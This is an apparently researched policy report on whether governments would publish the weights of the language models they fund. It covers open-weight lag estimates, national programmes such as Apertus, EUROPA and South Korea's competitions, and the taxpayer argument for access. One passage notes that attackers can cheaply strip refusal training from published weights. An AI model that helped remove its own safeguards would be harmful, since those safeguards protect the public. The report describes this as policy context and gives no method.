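# Would a government-funded frontier AI programme publish its model weights?

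## What it means for a government to publish model weights

Governments have begun to pay for their own large language models, the AI systems that answer questions and write text and code. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Switzerland has Apertus, and the United Arab Emirates backs Falcon. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as cases of a state choosing to build a model instead of buying access to one. The owner of such a model has to decide what to do with its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can publish the weights online for anyone to download, keep them and let people use the model through a service, or reserve the model for the government's own staff. The decision may well differ between a modest national model and one of the most capable in the world.

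### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them, in a fixed order, with other numbers called weights to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Nobody can work out how the model will behave by reading its weights, the way a programmer can by reading code.

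Producing a model's weights file costs far more than copying it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. At two bytes each, the model's 235 billion weights take up about 470 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Running a model takes hardware, which limits who gets the full benefit of a release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best for a single graphics processor scores twenty-three points below. This limit loosens with time, since models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

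Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model privately, without sending data to the developer, and can train it further for a particular job. Their only running cost is computing. The developer cannot alter or withdraw their copy, which matters to anyone building a service on it.

A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor use, filter outputs and ban customers, but it loses these safeguards when other people run their own copies. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published model, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which attackers removed it at low cost once they had access to the weights.

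### Why nobody can undo a release

An owner who regrets releasing a model's weights can take down the download page and change the licence on future versions, but neither step affects the copies people already have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer's options for controlling access, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently" on release. Zingg and colleagues describe this permanence as a benefit, since no supplier can cut off a user who has the weights and enough computing power.

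Flaws in a published model are also hard to fix. A software publisher can usually correct a flaw with a small update, but Zingg and colleagues find no method for language models that is both simple and robust. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" something, or to add safety training afterwards, do not hold up well against attack, and nobody can force a filter onto a copy that runs on someone else's machine. A robust fix would probably require retraining the model at great expense, and people who preferred the old version could still keep it.

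Licences give the owner limited control over how published weights are used. Epoch AI's database of models classes open-weight releases as unrestricted, restricted-use or non-commercial. A restriction gives the owner grounds to sue an identifiable company that breaks it, but does little to stop an anonymous user or one in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

A government that withholds its model weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. This is a reason to wait when officials are unsure how dangerous a model is. The strength of that reason depends on how much potential users would lose from the delay, and on whether the government can keep the weights secure in the meantime, since stolen weights cannot be recalled either.

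### Degrees of openness

People use "open" for several arrangements. Zingg and colleagues distinguish three components, each of which a developer can publish or withhold: the weights, the training data, and the pipeline. The pipeline is the code and documentation for preparing the data and for training, testing and serving the model.

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not anything else is released. One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose weights became public on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among open-weight models as of early December. Most releases that people call open include little beyond the weights. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable ones in August 2026 and found that none included the account of the training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative,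 which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

A *fully open* model comes with all three components. The closest example to a government-funded frontier model is Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. In practice, "all the data" means most of it. Unlike the weights, part of the data can also disappear after release, because some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and these can go dead. One collection of books has already vanished from a well-known open dataset in this way.

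Full openness gives outsiders less power to check a model than the comparison with open-source software suggests. Training is not deterministic, so running the same code twice on the same data produces different weights, and very few organisations could afford the second run anyway. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data, so they still have to trust whoever did the training. For a state model, that is the state or its contractor. Outsiders can still search the data, look for test questions that leaked into it and probe the weights directly, none of which a closed model allows.

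Under *structured access*, the operator keeps the weights and users send requests to the operator's computers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring closed model on public sale at the start of December 2026, is offered this way. A government could offer the same access to its ministries, approved researchers or every citizen, and could still change the terms or switch the service off.

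### Four kinds of state programme

Whether "the government" publishes a model depends on who holds the weights. Lu and colleagues sort public efforts by the body that does the work: a ministry or agency, a publicly funded institute or laboratory, or a company that the state owns, funds or can steer. They define building as strategic ownership and control over a model's development, whatever the legal form, so their definition doesn't settle who legally owns the weights. A slightly different division is more useful for the release decision. The entries below on ownership and release describe what each arrangement would normally imply, but a contract or statute can change any of them.

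| Programme | Who builds the model | Who normally owns the weights | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a university consortium | Researchers at universities and public computing centres | The universities, under their agreement with one another | The consortium, within the conditions of the grant |
| Competition among firms | Companies that the state picks and supports with money, chips or data | The company that trained the model | The company, unless the rules of the competition settle it |
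| State-owned institute | The institute's employees | The institute, and through it the state | The institute's management, or the ministry above it |
| Single secured national project | Officials and contractors under security rules | The state, subject to any rights its contractors keep | Senior officials, probably with the security agencies |

When a government funds a model through a grant, it has most of its influence before work starts, when it writes the conditions. If the conditions don't cover release, the academics decide, and publishing helps their careers. The consortium behind Apertus released everything.

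If a government funds a model through a competition, the winning firm keeps the model and may want to sell access to it. The firm then has a reason to keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one. The state can prevent this by making publication a condition of support, but strong firms may then decide not to enter. The competition's rules are therefore a better guide to whether the weights will be published than the government's general attitude to openness.

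The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes Falcon, is a state-backed institute. It is close enough to the state that a ministry could overrule its researchers without renegotiating a contract. Researchers in a single national project would have even less say over a release, because most of the people who could approve it would be responsible for protecting secrets, and none of them would need to publish to succeed.

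Across all four, a state may not have the right to publish everything it paid for. Lu and colleagues describe governments that take an existing open-weight model and train it further on national data. They say this leaves the government in full control of the adapted weights. The original licence may still carry conditions, however. They also describe governments that license a company's proprietary model and adapt it. The adapted weights still contain the company's work, so the state would presumably need the company's consent to release them.

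### One question in two parts

Whether a state would publish a model behind the frontier is a separate question from whether it would publish one at the frontier, because the harm a release can add depends on what people can already download. If anyone can already get an equally capable model from Moonshot or Alibaba, a state model adds local languages or a more trusted developer, and it gives criminals little they did not already have. A frontier release would give everyone abilities that only a few operators had controlled until then.

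The best open-weight model is a workable dividing line for judging whether a state model's release is behind the frontier. On the index that Raschka uses, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, and the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. A state model at 330 would clearly be behind the frontier. One at 350 would trail the best closed model but be the most capable open-weight model in the world, so most of the worries about a frontier release would apply to it in a milder form. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models, measured in time, is the *open lag*, which is how long a capability takes to appear in an open-weight model after it first appears in a closed one.

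### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many standard tests into one score. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They resampled the test results many times, recalculated the index each time, and treated the leading model as not significantly better if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

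That test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be the higher one. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

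AISI measured a narrower ability, attacking computer systems, and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Its testers used 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or taking a program apart, and several simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older. On that network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Its unpublished figure for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers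 have similar tools without the safeguards, and a state that published a frontier model would eliminate that time.

Newer estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in general capability are close to Epoch AI's. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in September 2026, based on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. It also estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, which implies that they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

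The latest measurement is Raschka's, from 3 December. He defines an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's method resembles Epoch AI's stricter test, which gave a lag of six months in the spring, but he uses a different index, so the lag may not really have halved to three months.

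Open models lag further behind on cyber tasks. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* measured the gap using a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported in August that it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. A government worried mainly about hacking should therefore assume a gap closer to six months than three.

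The lag could also widen. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models, could fall up to nine months behind. The article cites tighter American rules on renting advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This is a forecast, and Raschka's December figure does not yet show the lag widening. If it did widen, a state model could trail the closed frontier by more than today's lag and still be the best model available for download.

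These measurements all compare models that the public can use. A laboratory may have a model that reaches a given score some time before it sells access to that model, and a secured national project might never submit its model to a public test. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether a model the state withheld was at the frontier or well behind it.

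## What publicly funded programmes have released so far

Governments that pay for a language model usually publish its weights. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez (2026) found that 43 of 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China had published their weights or promised to. The models that these governments trained from scratch all trail the frontier by a wide margin, and most of the others adapt models that anyone could already download. The count is therefore strong evidence of how states treat models behind the frontier. How far it applies to a leading model depends on why each programme published, and their reasons differ a good deal.

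### Universities and a state institute

An early example is BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, or weights, which an international group of researchers published in July 2022. Hugging Face, an American AI company, and its partners trained it on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer near Paris, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2024). France mainly contributed time on the machine, and the researchers wrote the licence themselves. It let anyone download and use the weights but banned a list of harmful uses. BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced two years earlier. In model size, at least, public researchers were closer to the leading companies then than they are now.

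Switzerland's Apertus, the fully open model from the previous section, comes from two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published its first version, with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and resell the model. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) ranks Apertus below the frontier but reports that the canton of Ticino trained it further to translate confidential documents, and that the resulting model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

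A consortium of Portuguese universities and research institutes released the AI model Amalia in July 2026, along with its training data and source code, under an open-source licence, according to The News International's *Portugal debuts first open-source AI model as Europe pushes for tech sovereignty*. The consortium built Amalia with government backing, €5.5 million ($6.26 million) from the EU's recovery fund, and the use of two public supercomputers, Deucalion and MareNostrum 5. Others can build applications on the model, and the first include a museum guide, a lesson-planning assistant and decision-support tools for the Portuguese Navy. Portugal published the model despite the naval use, and a navy can still keep its own data and adapted version private.

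The largest release of this kind came from Abu Dhabi. On 3 September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the state-funded Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published six models under the name K2 Horizon. The smallest runs on devices such as smartwatches, and the largest has 375 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the first Apertus. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that the release included the weights, training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Outsiders can use these checkpoints to see when a model developed an ability or a fault. Xing wanted to set a reference point for openness and to persuade policymakers that an open model can also perform well.

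A year earlier the same university and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had released K2-Think. Chavez describes it as a flagship project, but it was adapted from Qwen 2.5, whose weights Alibaba had already published. Abu Dhabi gave up much less by releasing it than by releasing K2 Horizon with all its data and code.

Academic researchers led most of these projects, though not BLOOM. Publishing helps academics' careers, so a government that puts them in charge of a project can expect openness almost by default.

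### Funders that ask for openness

The European Commission made openness a condition of its largest model project. In February 2026 it opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a European model with more than 400 billion parameters. On 19 June it chose a single winner, the EUROPA consortium, which is led by the Italian company Domyn and includes Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. The model is to cover all 24 official EU languages and be openly available to businesses, researchers and public bodies (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*).

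The prize is up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's network of public supercomputers, for one year, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. Domyn also has its own 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips and private backers, including Abu Dhabi's G42. Domyn has declined to disclose its funding in detail, so outsiders can't work out what share of the cost the public is paying.

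The newsletter article *Sovereign Compute* reports that, to win, the consortium had to commit to open-science principles and to broad public access to the resulting models. That commitment might not require publishing the weights, because an official could describe a free online service as broad public access. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, was more specific. He told Reuters in June, in a report on CNA, that the model would be fully open-source and reproducible, and that companies and governments could run it on their own machines at no cost.

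Sharka promised EUROPA within a year, and at the end of October 2026 Domyn was still developing it. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) gives its planned size as about 500 billion parameters and its planned release date as 2027. On 20 October Domyn released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model it had trained on the public supercomputer Leonardo. Domyn Edge shows that the company can train a model on EuroHPC machines, but EUROPA will be over a hundred times larger.

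The Commission committed to making EUROPA open before anyone knew how capable it would be. It defined "frontier" by model size, which is a poor guide to ability. If EUROPA trails the best open-weight models at release, keeping the promise will add little risk. If it turned out to lead the field, officials who wanted to withhold it would have to abandon terms they had set themselves. This makes the promise the most informative on record, although the Commission risks little by making it as long as everyone expects the model to be behind.

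The US National Science Foundation has also funded open models. In August 2025 it announced $75 million for a project led by Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models that scientists can inspect and adapt. Nvidia added $77 million. Publishing the models is the purpose of the funding, so offering them only through an online service would not be enough. However, Ai2 works at a modest scale. The largest of its Olmo 3 models, which it published in November 2025 with their data and code, has 32 billion parameters.

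France put €100 million into Current AI, a non-profit that began at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and wants to offer a free public alternative to commercial AI. Its other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. Commitments exceed $400 million, and Current AI hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*). None of the backers expects a financial return, which removes one common reason to keep a model closed. Current AI had only just started spending in July 2026, so it has little record of releases yet.

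### Companies that compete for state support

A government that supports companies cannot rely on the academic habit of publishing. South Korea is the best test of what happens in that case. In 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT started a competition to build the country's most capable home-grown model. Five teams entered the first round, and the ministry planned to narrow them to two.

In January 2026 the ministry cut two teams instead of one, amid a dispute over foreign technology (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). One of the two, Naver Cloud, had used open-source technology from Alibaba. The ministry's rule that models must not depend on foreign developers was meant to secure independence, but it also makes publication simpler, because a Korean company that trains its own weights from scratch needs no foreign supplier's consent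 to release them.

SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, has the fullest public record. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the online edition of the think tank CNAS's index of government-backed projects, gives its size as 519 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, in this case 33 billion, to process each fragment of text. The ministry gave the project grants through two of its agencies, while SK Telecom obtained its own Nvidia H200 chips, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536. Training took about 73 days.

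SK Telecom published the weights of A.X K1, the model it entered in the competition, under Apache 2.0. According to CNAS, the ministry explicitly framed its programme around open-source models that other companies could use commercially, so the release matched what the funder wanted. It is also a counterexample to the worry that a company that wins state support will keep its main model closed and publish a weaker one.

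LG AI Research also released an open-weight model, K-EXAONE. It came seventh in a worldwide ranking of open-weight models in January 2026 that also included six Chinese and three American models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026). This state-backed model was fairly close to the best that people could already download, but still below it.

By August the competition had four entrants again, after the start-up Motif Technologies took a vacant place. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests. That was tenth in the world and the best score from any country other than the United States and China. The ministry still eliminated Motif, judging its model less usable and less widely applicable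 than the others. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinion for 35 and user evaluations for 25. Scoring entries this way rewards adoption over raw capability, and open weights help adoption.

India supports both companies and universities. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, part of which pays for chips that developers can rent at a subsidised price. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, officials showed one Indian model from the start-up Sarvam and another, Param2, from BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Chavez lists BharatGen among the projects that train models from scratch and publish their weights. India now has eleven projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country, but several provide computing power and have no model to release.

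### South Korea's separate frontier programme

In October 2026 South Korea announced a second, much larger effort. Officials had begun to doubt the original competition in April, when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model far more capable than they had planned for. The competition had aimed for about 95% of the performance of leading global models, a target that officials concede is now harder to reach, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

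The new programme would receive 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from the state. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won for training data. Companies would have to match the state's money, bringing the total to at least 9.4 trillion won. The state's share alone is more than 500 times the EU grant behind Amalia.

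The ministry also plans to provide the money in a new way, by buying a stake, perhaps in a company set up for the purpose, so that the public can share in the returns. As a shareholder, the state would share the company's interest in selling access to a closed model. The company could publish the weights and still survive by selling hosting and support, but any ministry official who argued for publishing would have to explain the effect on the value of the state's shares, which the researchers who released Apertus and Amalia did not have to do.

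Officials also describe the new model differently. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, called it a national security and strategic asset at a briefing reported by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the National Assembly that Korea needed it partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. The terms the ministry set out in October do not settle whether the developer would publish the weights. The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* reports that the ministry will choose a lead developer by tender after parliament votes on the budget in December, and could name the winner in February 2027. Any release condition would naturally go in the tender.

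The programme's aim is lower than its name suggests. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and said Korea could hope to come close to the best Chinese open models. Publishing the weights of a model at that level would add little risk as long as the Chinese models stayed available for download. Publication would look much riskier if Korea did better than planned or if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models.

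Meanwhile, the original competition continues and aims to bring Korean models closer to the open-weight systems used worldwide. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told The Korea Times that users may prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would weaken the case for paying for both. The openly published track could then lose its funding to one with no commitment to publish.

### The wider count, and the models that stayed closed

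The individual cases fit a broader pattern. CNAS started its index to track projects that governments back with material public investment and tie to national strategic interests. The first edition covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. (The August 2026 edition covers 184 projects in 67 countries, and about 63 of the projects involve models.) Chavez, who co-wrote the index, divided the 50 language models as follows.

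| Status of the weights, January 2026 | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published under a permissive licence | 26 | 52% |
| Published with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use | 11 | 22% |
| Promised as open, not yet released | 6 | 12% |
| Closed | 3 | 6% |
| Unclear | 4 | 8% |

Chavez's headline figure of 86% open includes the six projects that had only promised to publish. Without them, 37 projects, or 74%, had published something, so publication is the normal outcome even on the lowest count. The share would reach 94% if all six kept their promises and all four unclear cases turned out to be open.

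Many of the 50 projects had little to decide about releasing their weights. Of the 40 that disclosed how they built their model, 23 used someone else's open-weight model for at least part of the work, most often Meta's Llama. Such projects generally release under the original model's licence. Anyone could already download the original model, and the government's additions were mostly local languages, documents and knowledge. The other 17 projects built their models entirely from scratch, so their decisions were closer to the one a state with its own frontier model would face.

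The three closed projects are Brazil's SoberanIA, which was closed at launch; Oman's Moein, which government staff use internally; and a pilot for public administration by the Vietnamese company Viettel. At least two of them are tools for officials, and a ministry might keep such a tool to itself because it contains government data or because nobody outside has asked for it. Nothing suggests that any of the three was too capable to publish. They show that a state will keep a model closed when it has no outside users to serve, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat a dangerous one.

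### How far these models are from the frontier

The table below brings the cases together. "Parameters" refers to the largest model in each release.

| Programme | Public support and scale | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Time on a French state supercomputer; 176 billion parameters | Published | Licence that bans listed uses |
| Apertus, Switzerland, first version | Public universities and supercomputer; 70 billion parameters | Published with data and code | Apache 2.0 |
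| Amalia, Portugal | €5.5 million of EU funds and supercomputer time | Published with data and code | Open-source licence |
| K2 Horizon, Abu Dhabi | State-funded institute; 375 billion parameters | Published with data, code and checkpoints | The institute's own policy of openness |
| EUROPA, EU | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC for a year; about 500 billion parameters planned | Promised for 2027 | Openness a condition of winning |
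| Ai2, United States | $75 million from the National Science Foundation | Published for Olmo 3; more to come | Openness the purpose of the award |
| A.X K1, South Korea | Ministry grants; 519 billion parameters | Published | Apache 2.0, in a programme that favours open commercial use |
| BharatGen, India | Government-funded consortium | Published | Open weights |
| Korean frontier programme | 4.7 trillion won of state equity planned | Not yet trained | No release term announced by October 2026 |
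| SoberanIA, Brazil | Government-backed | Closed at launch | |
| Moein, Oman | Government-backed | Closed | Internal government use |
| Viettel pilot, Vietnam | Government-backed | Closed | Administrative pilot |

These models are all much smaller than the largest open-weight models. CNAS compares them with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A.X K1 and the planned EUROPA model are each a little under 20% of that size, K2 Horizon is about 13%, and the first Apertus is 2.5%. About two-thirds of the models in the index that governments trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

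Parameter counts can overstate the effort behind a mixture-of-experts model, because most of its parameters are idle at any moment. Training compute is a better measure. A common approximation is six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of text that the model trains on). A.X K1 has 33 billion active parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model that Alibaba gave away. A.X K1 therefore has over twice as many parameters as Qwen3-235B but took less than half the compute to train.

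Test scores also suggest that the teams left in the Korean ministry's programme are well behind the world's best model. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that, after the ministry eliminated Motif, the remaining teams' models scored 37 (Upstage), 35 (SK Telecom) and 31 (LG AI Research). Motif scored 47 and ranked tenth, so the world's best model must have scored at least 47, and the three remaining models reached at most 79%, 74% and 66% of its score. An index point is not a fixed unit of ability, and the ministry may have measured its 95% target differently, but the gap is large in any case.

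CNAS concludes that every from-scratch model in its index lags far behind the frontier. Motif 3 is probably the closest to an exception among state-backed models, but nine models were ahead of it.

### Whether the pattern carries over to a frontier model

None of the 43 open projects produced a frontier model, so their record does not show whether a government would publish one. The record would look the same whether governments intended to publish every model they built or only those behind the frontier. Another hundred national models of the same kind would make the estimate for ordinary models more precise but would still provide almost no evidence about a leading one.

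Part of the trouble is how CNAS chose its projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which sets out its method, leaves out the United States and China, where companies have developed almost all of the top-ranked models. This suits an index of countries trying to catch up, but it excludes the two states most likely to have a frontier model of their own. The funding threshold for a model project is also low, at $250,000 of public money, so that poorer countries are not left out. Each project counts once, whatever it cost.

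The way CNAS finds projects may also bias the sample towards open ones. Its researchers monitor Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and drop projects with too little documentation. A ministry that publishes its weights with a technical report is easy to find and verify, whereas an intelligence agency will not announce a model it trains for its own analysts. CNAS acknowledges that it may miss initiatives that governments have not made public. The true share of closed state models is therefore probably higher than 6%, though nobody can say by how much.

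The record also includes no single national project run under security rules, which is one way a state could build a frontier model. It covers university consortia, competing companies and state institutes. If a state built its most capable model through such a national project, the release practices of Swiss and Portuguese academics would be a poor guide to whether it would publish the weights.

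The reasons for openness remain as models improve. Governments would still want adoption and independence from foreign suppliers, and researchers would still want credit. This is a good reason not to assume that a frontier model would stay closed. Moonshot, a private company, published Kimi K3.1 Pro when it was only about two months behind the best closed model. But greater capability also brings new reasons to withhold a model, and these can outweigh the reasons to publish it.

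Meta is the clearest example of a developer whose past releases did not predict its later decision. It published the Llama models for years, and governments built more of their own models on Llama than on any other family. When Meta developed the more capable Muse Spark, its reviewers found that the model crossed the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological capabilities before safeguards were added. Chavez recounts that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, then said Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its current form. The comparison with a state is loose, because a company has commercial reasons to keep a model closed that a state may not share.

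The funding terms are a better guide to what a frontier programme would do than the number of releases. The EU and the National Science Foundation both made openness a condition of their funding, and a funder could do the same for a frontier model. Publication would still not be certain, because a government can change its own terms, but anyone who wanted to withhold the weights would have to justify it. South Korea will be the first to show what a government does when more is at stake. The same ministry already backs a competition whose entrants publish their weights, and it will soon have to decide what to require of a company in which it holds shares and whose model it regards as a strategic asset.

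## Whether citizens can claim weights their taxes paid for

Governments have so far published models because the researchers wanted to or because a funder made it a condition of funding. Neither reason gives taxpayers any say. Some campaigners think taxpayers should have one, arguing that people are entitled to a copy of work they paid for. Current law hardly supports that claim, since it often allows public bodies to publish weights but rarely requires them to. Voters have recently pressed for more control over AI, which is a different demand from access to the weights.

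### The argument from public money

The campaign began with ordinary software. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity, wants legislators to require that publicly financed software for the public sector carry a licence letting anyone use, study, share and improve it. Its open letter, *Public Money? Public Code!*, has the slogan "If it is public money, it should be public code as well!" By November 2026, 39,366 people and 240 organisations had signed it.

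FSFE also gives practical reasons for sharing code. Public bodies don't each have to pay for the same application, they can change supplier without losing their software, and any competent programmer can fix a security hole. Sharing model weights brings the same savings and independence, and the Swiss canton of Ticino got both when it adapted Apertus. It brings less of the security benefit, because flaws in weights are much harder to find and fix than flaws in code.

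The FSFE's demand covers only software developed for the public sector. That would include a model that translates court papers, but might not include a general model that a ministry funds to help the country's industry.

*The World's Most Prolific Public Domain Publisher*, a 2026 article on American copyright law from the non-profit Authors Alliance, argues more broadly that the public should own everything the state produces, including reports, photographs and possibly academic research. An employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write at work, and legislators and judges work for the state, which works for the public. "Taxpayers, after all, foot the entire bill for their government," Authors Alliance writes. It offers this as the reasoning the Supreme Court should have adopted, and acknowledges that it would upset settled expectations. The reasoning also applies best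 to people the state employs, and a company that trains a model under contract is not an employee in the same sense.

Paying for a model through taxes does not by itself entitle citizens to its weights, because taxpayers also fund warships and police databases and have no right to possess either. Unlike a warship, though, a model can be copied without depriving anyone else of it. Together, public funding and free copying give good reason to presume that the weights should be released. A government can rebut that presumption by showing that release would do serious harm or that the public would benefit more from another arrangement. Harm is much easier to show for a model at the frontier than for one behind it.

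The presumption also weakens when taxpayers fund only part of the model. In South Korea's planned frontier programme, companies must at least match the state's money, so the public would pay for half the model at most. Anyone with an internet connection could also download published weights, including foreigners who paid nothing. Korean taxpayers would lose little from this if the model is ordinary, but they could lose a commercial or military lead if it is unusually capable.

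### A file or a working service

Most taxpayers could do nothing with the weights of a large model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), who favour openness, make this objection in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, where they call weights on their own "inert". Somebody has to supply the computers, adapt the model to local needs, connect it to other tools and build an interface before an ordinary person can use it. By contrast, a volunteer with a normal computer could run, change and pass on traditional open-source software.

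Tan and colleagues compare large open models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so big that readers must hire a guide to find anything. The books are still a public good, but only people who can pay for the guide benefit much from them. Tan and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for running and maintaining models as well as training them, and publicly accountable institutions to host them. They call this *public AI*. Tan works for the Public AI Network, which promotes the idea, and for Current AI, the non-profit that France helped to fund.

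Download figures give the objection some support. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. Tan and colleagues report that in late January 2026 a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had about 6 million downloads a month, while a model of similar size from the non-profit laboratory Ai2 had 170,000. Few people may notice if a government publishes its weights and does nothing more. But download counts are a poor measure of benefit, because a hospital or tax office needs only one copy to serve thousands of people.

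Tan and colleagues also respond to the objection that companies already host open models cheaply. They point out that hosts can withdraw a service whenever they like, as Alibaba did in April 2026 when it ended the free version of its Qwen Code tool. This is a fair reason to want a public host, but an even better reason to want the weights, since another host can take over a published model if the first withdraws. A government can withdraw a service too, and citizens who have only the service would then have nothing.

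For a model behind the frontier, a state can usually publish the weights and run a service as well, because publishing costs very little once the model is trained. The objection therefore counts against governments that publish weights without offering a service. It is a reason to withhold weights only when publication would make the service worse or more dangerous. That could happen at the frontier, where the operator could not enforce its safeguards on published copies of the model.

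### Copyright and the contractor gap

The American law closest to the campaigners' principle is section 105 of the Copyright Act of 1976, which denies US copyright to any work that a federal officer or employee prepares as part of official duties. Authors Alliance could find no other country that gives up copyright in its government's works so completely. If federal employees trained a model themselves, anyone who obtained the weights could copy and alter them in the United States without a licence.

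Section 105 removes a legal barrier to copying the weights but does not require an agency to hand them over, so the agency can keep them private indefinitely even if they are not under copyright.

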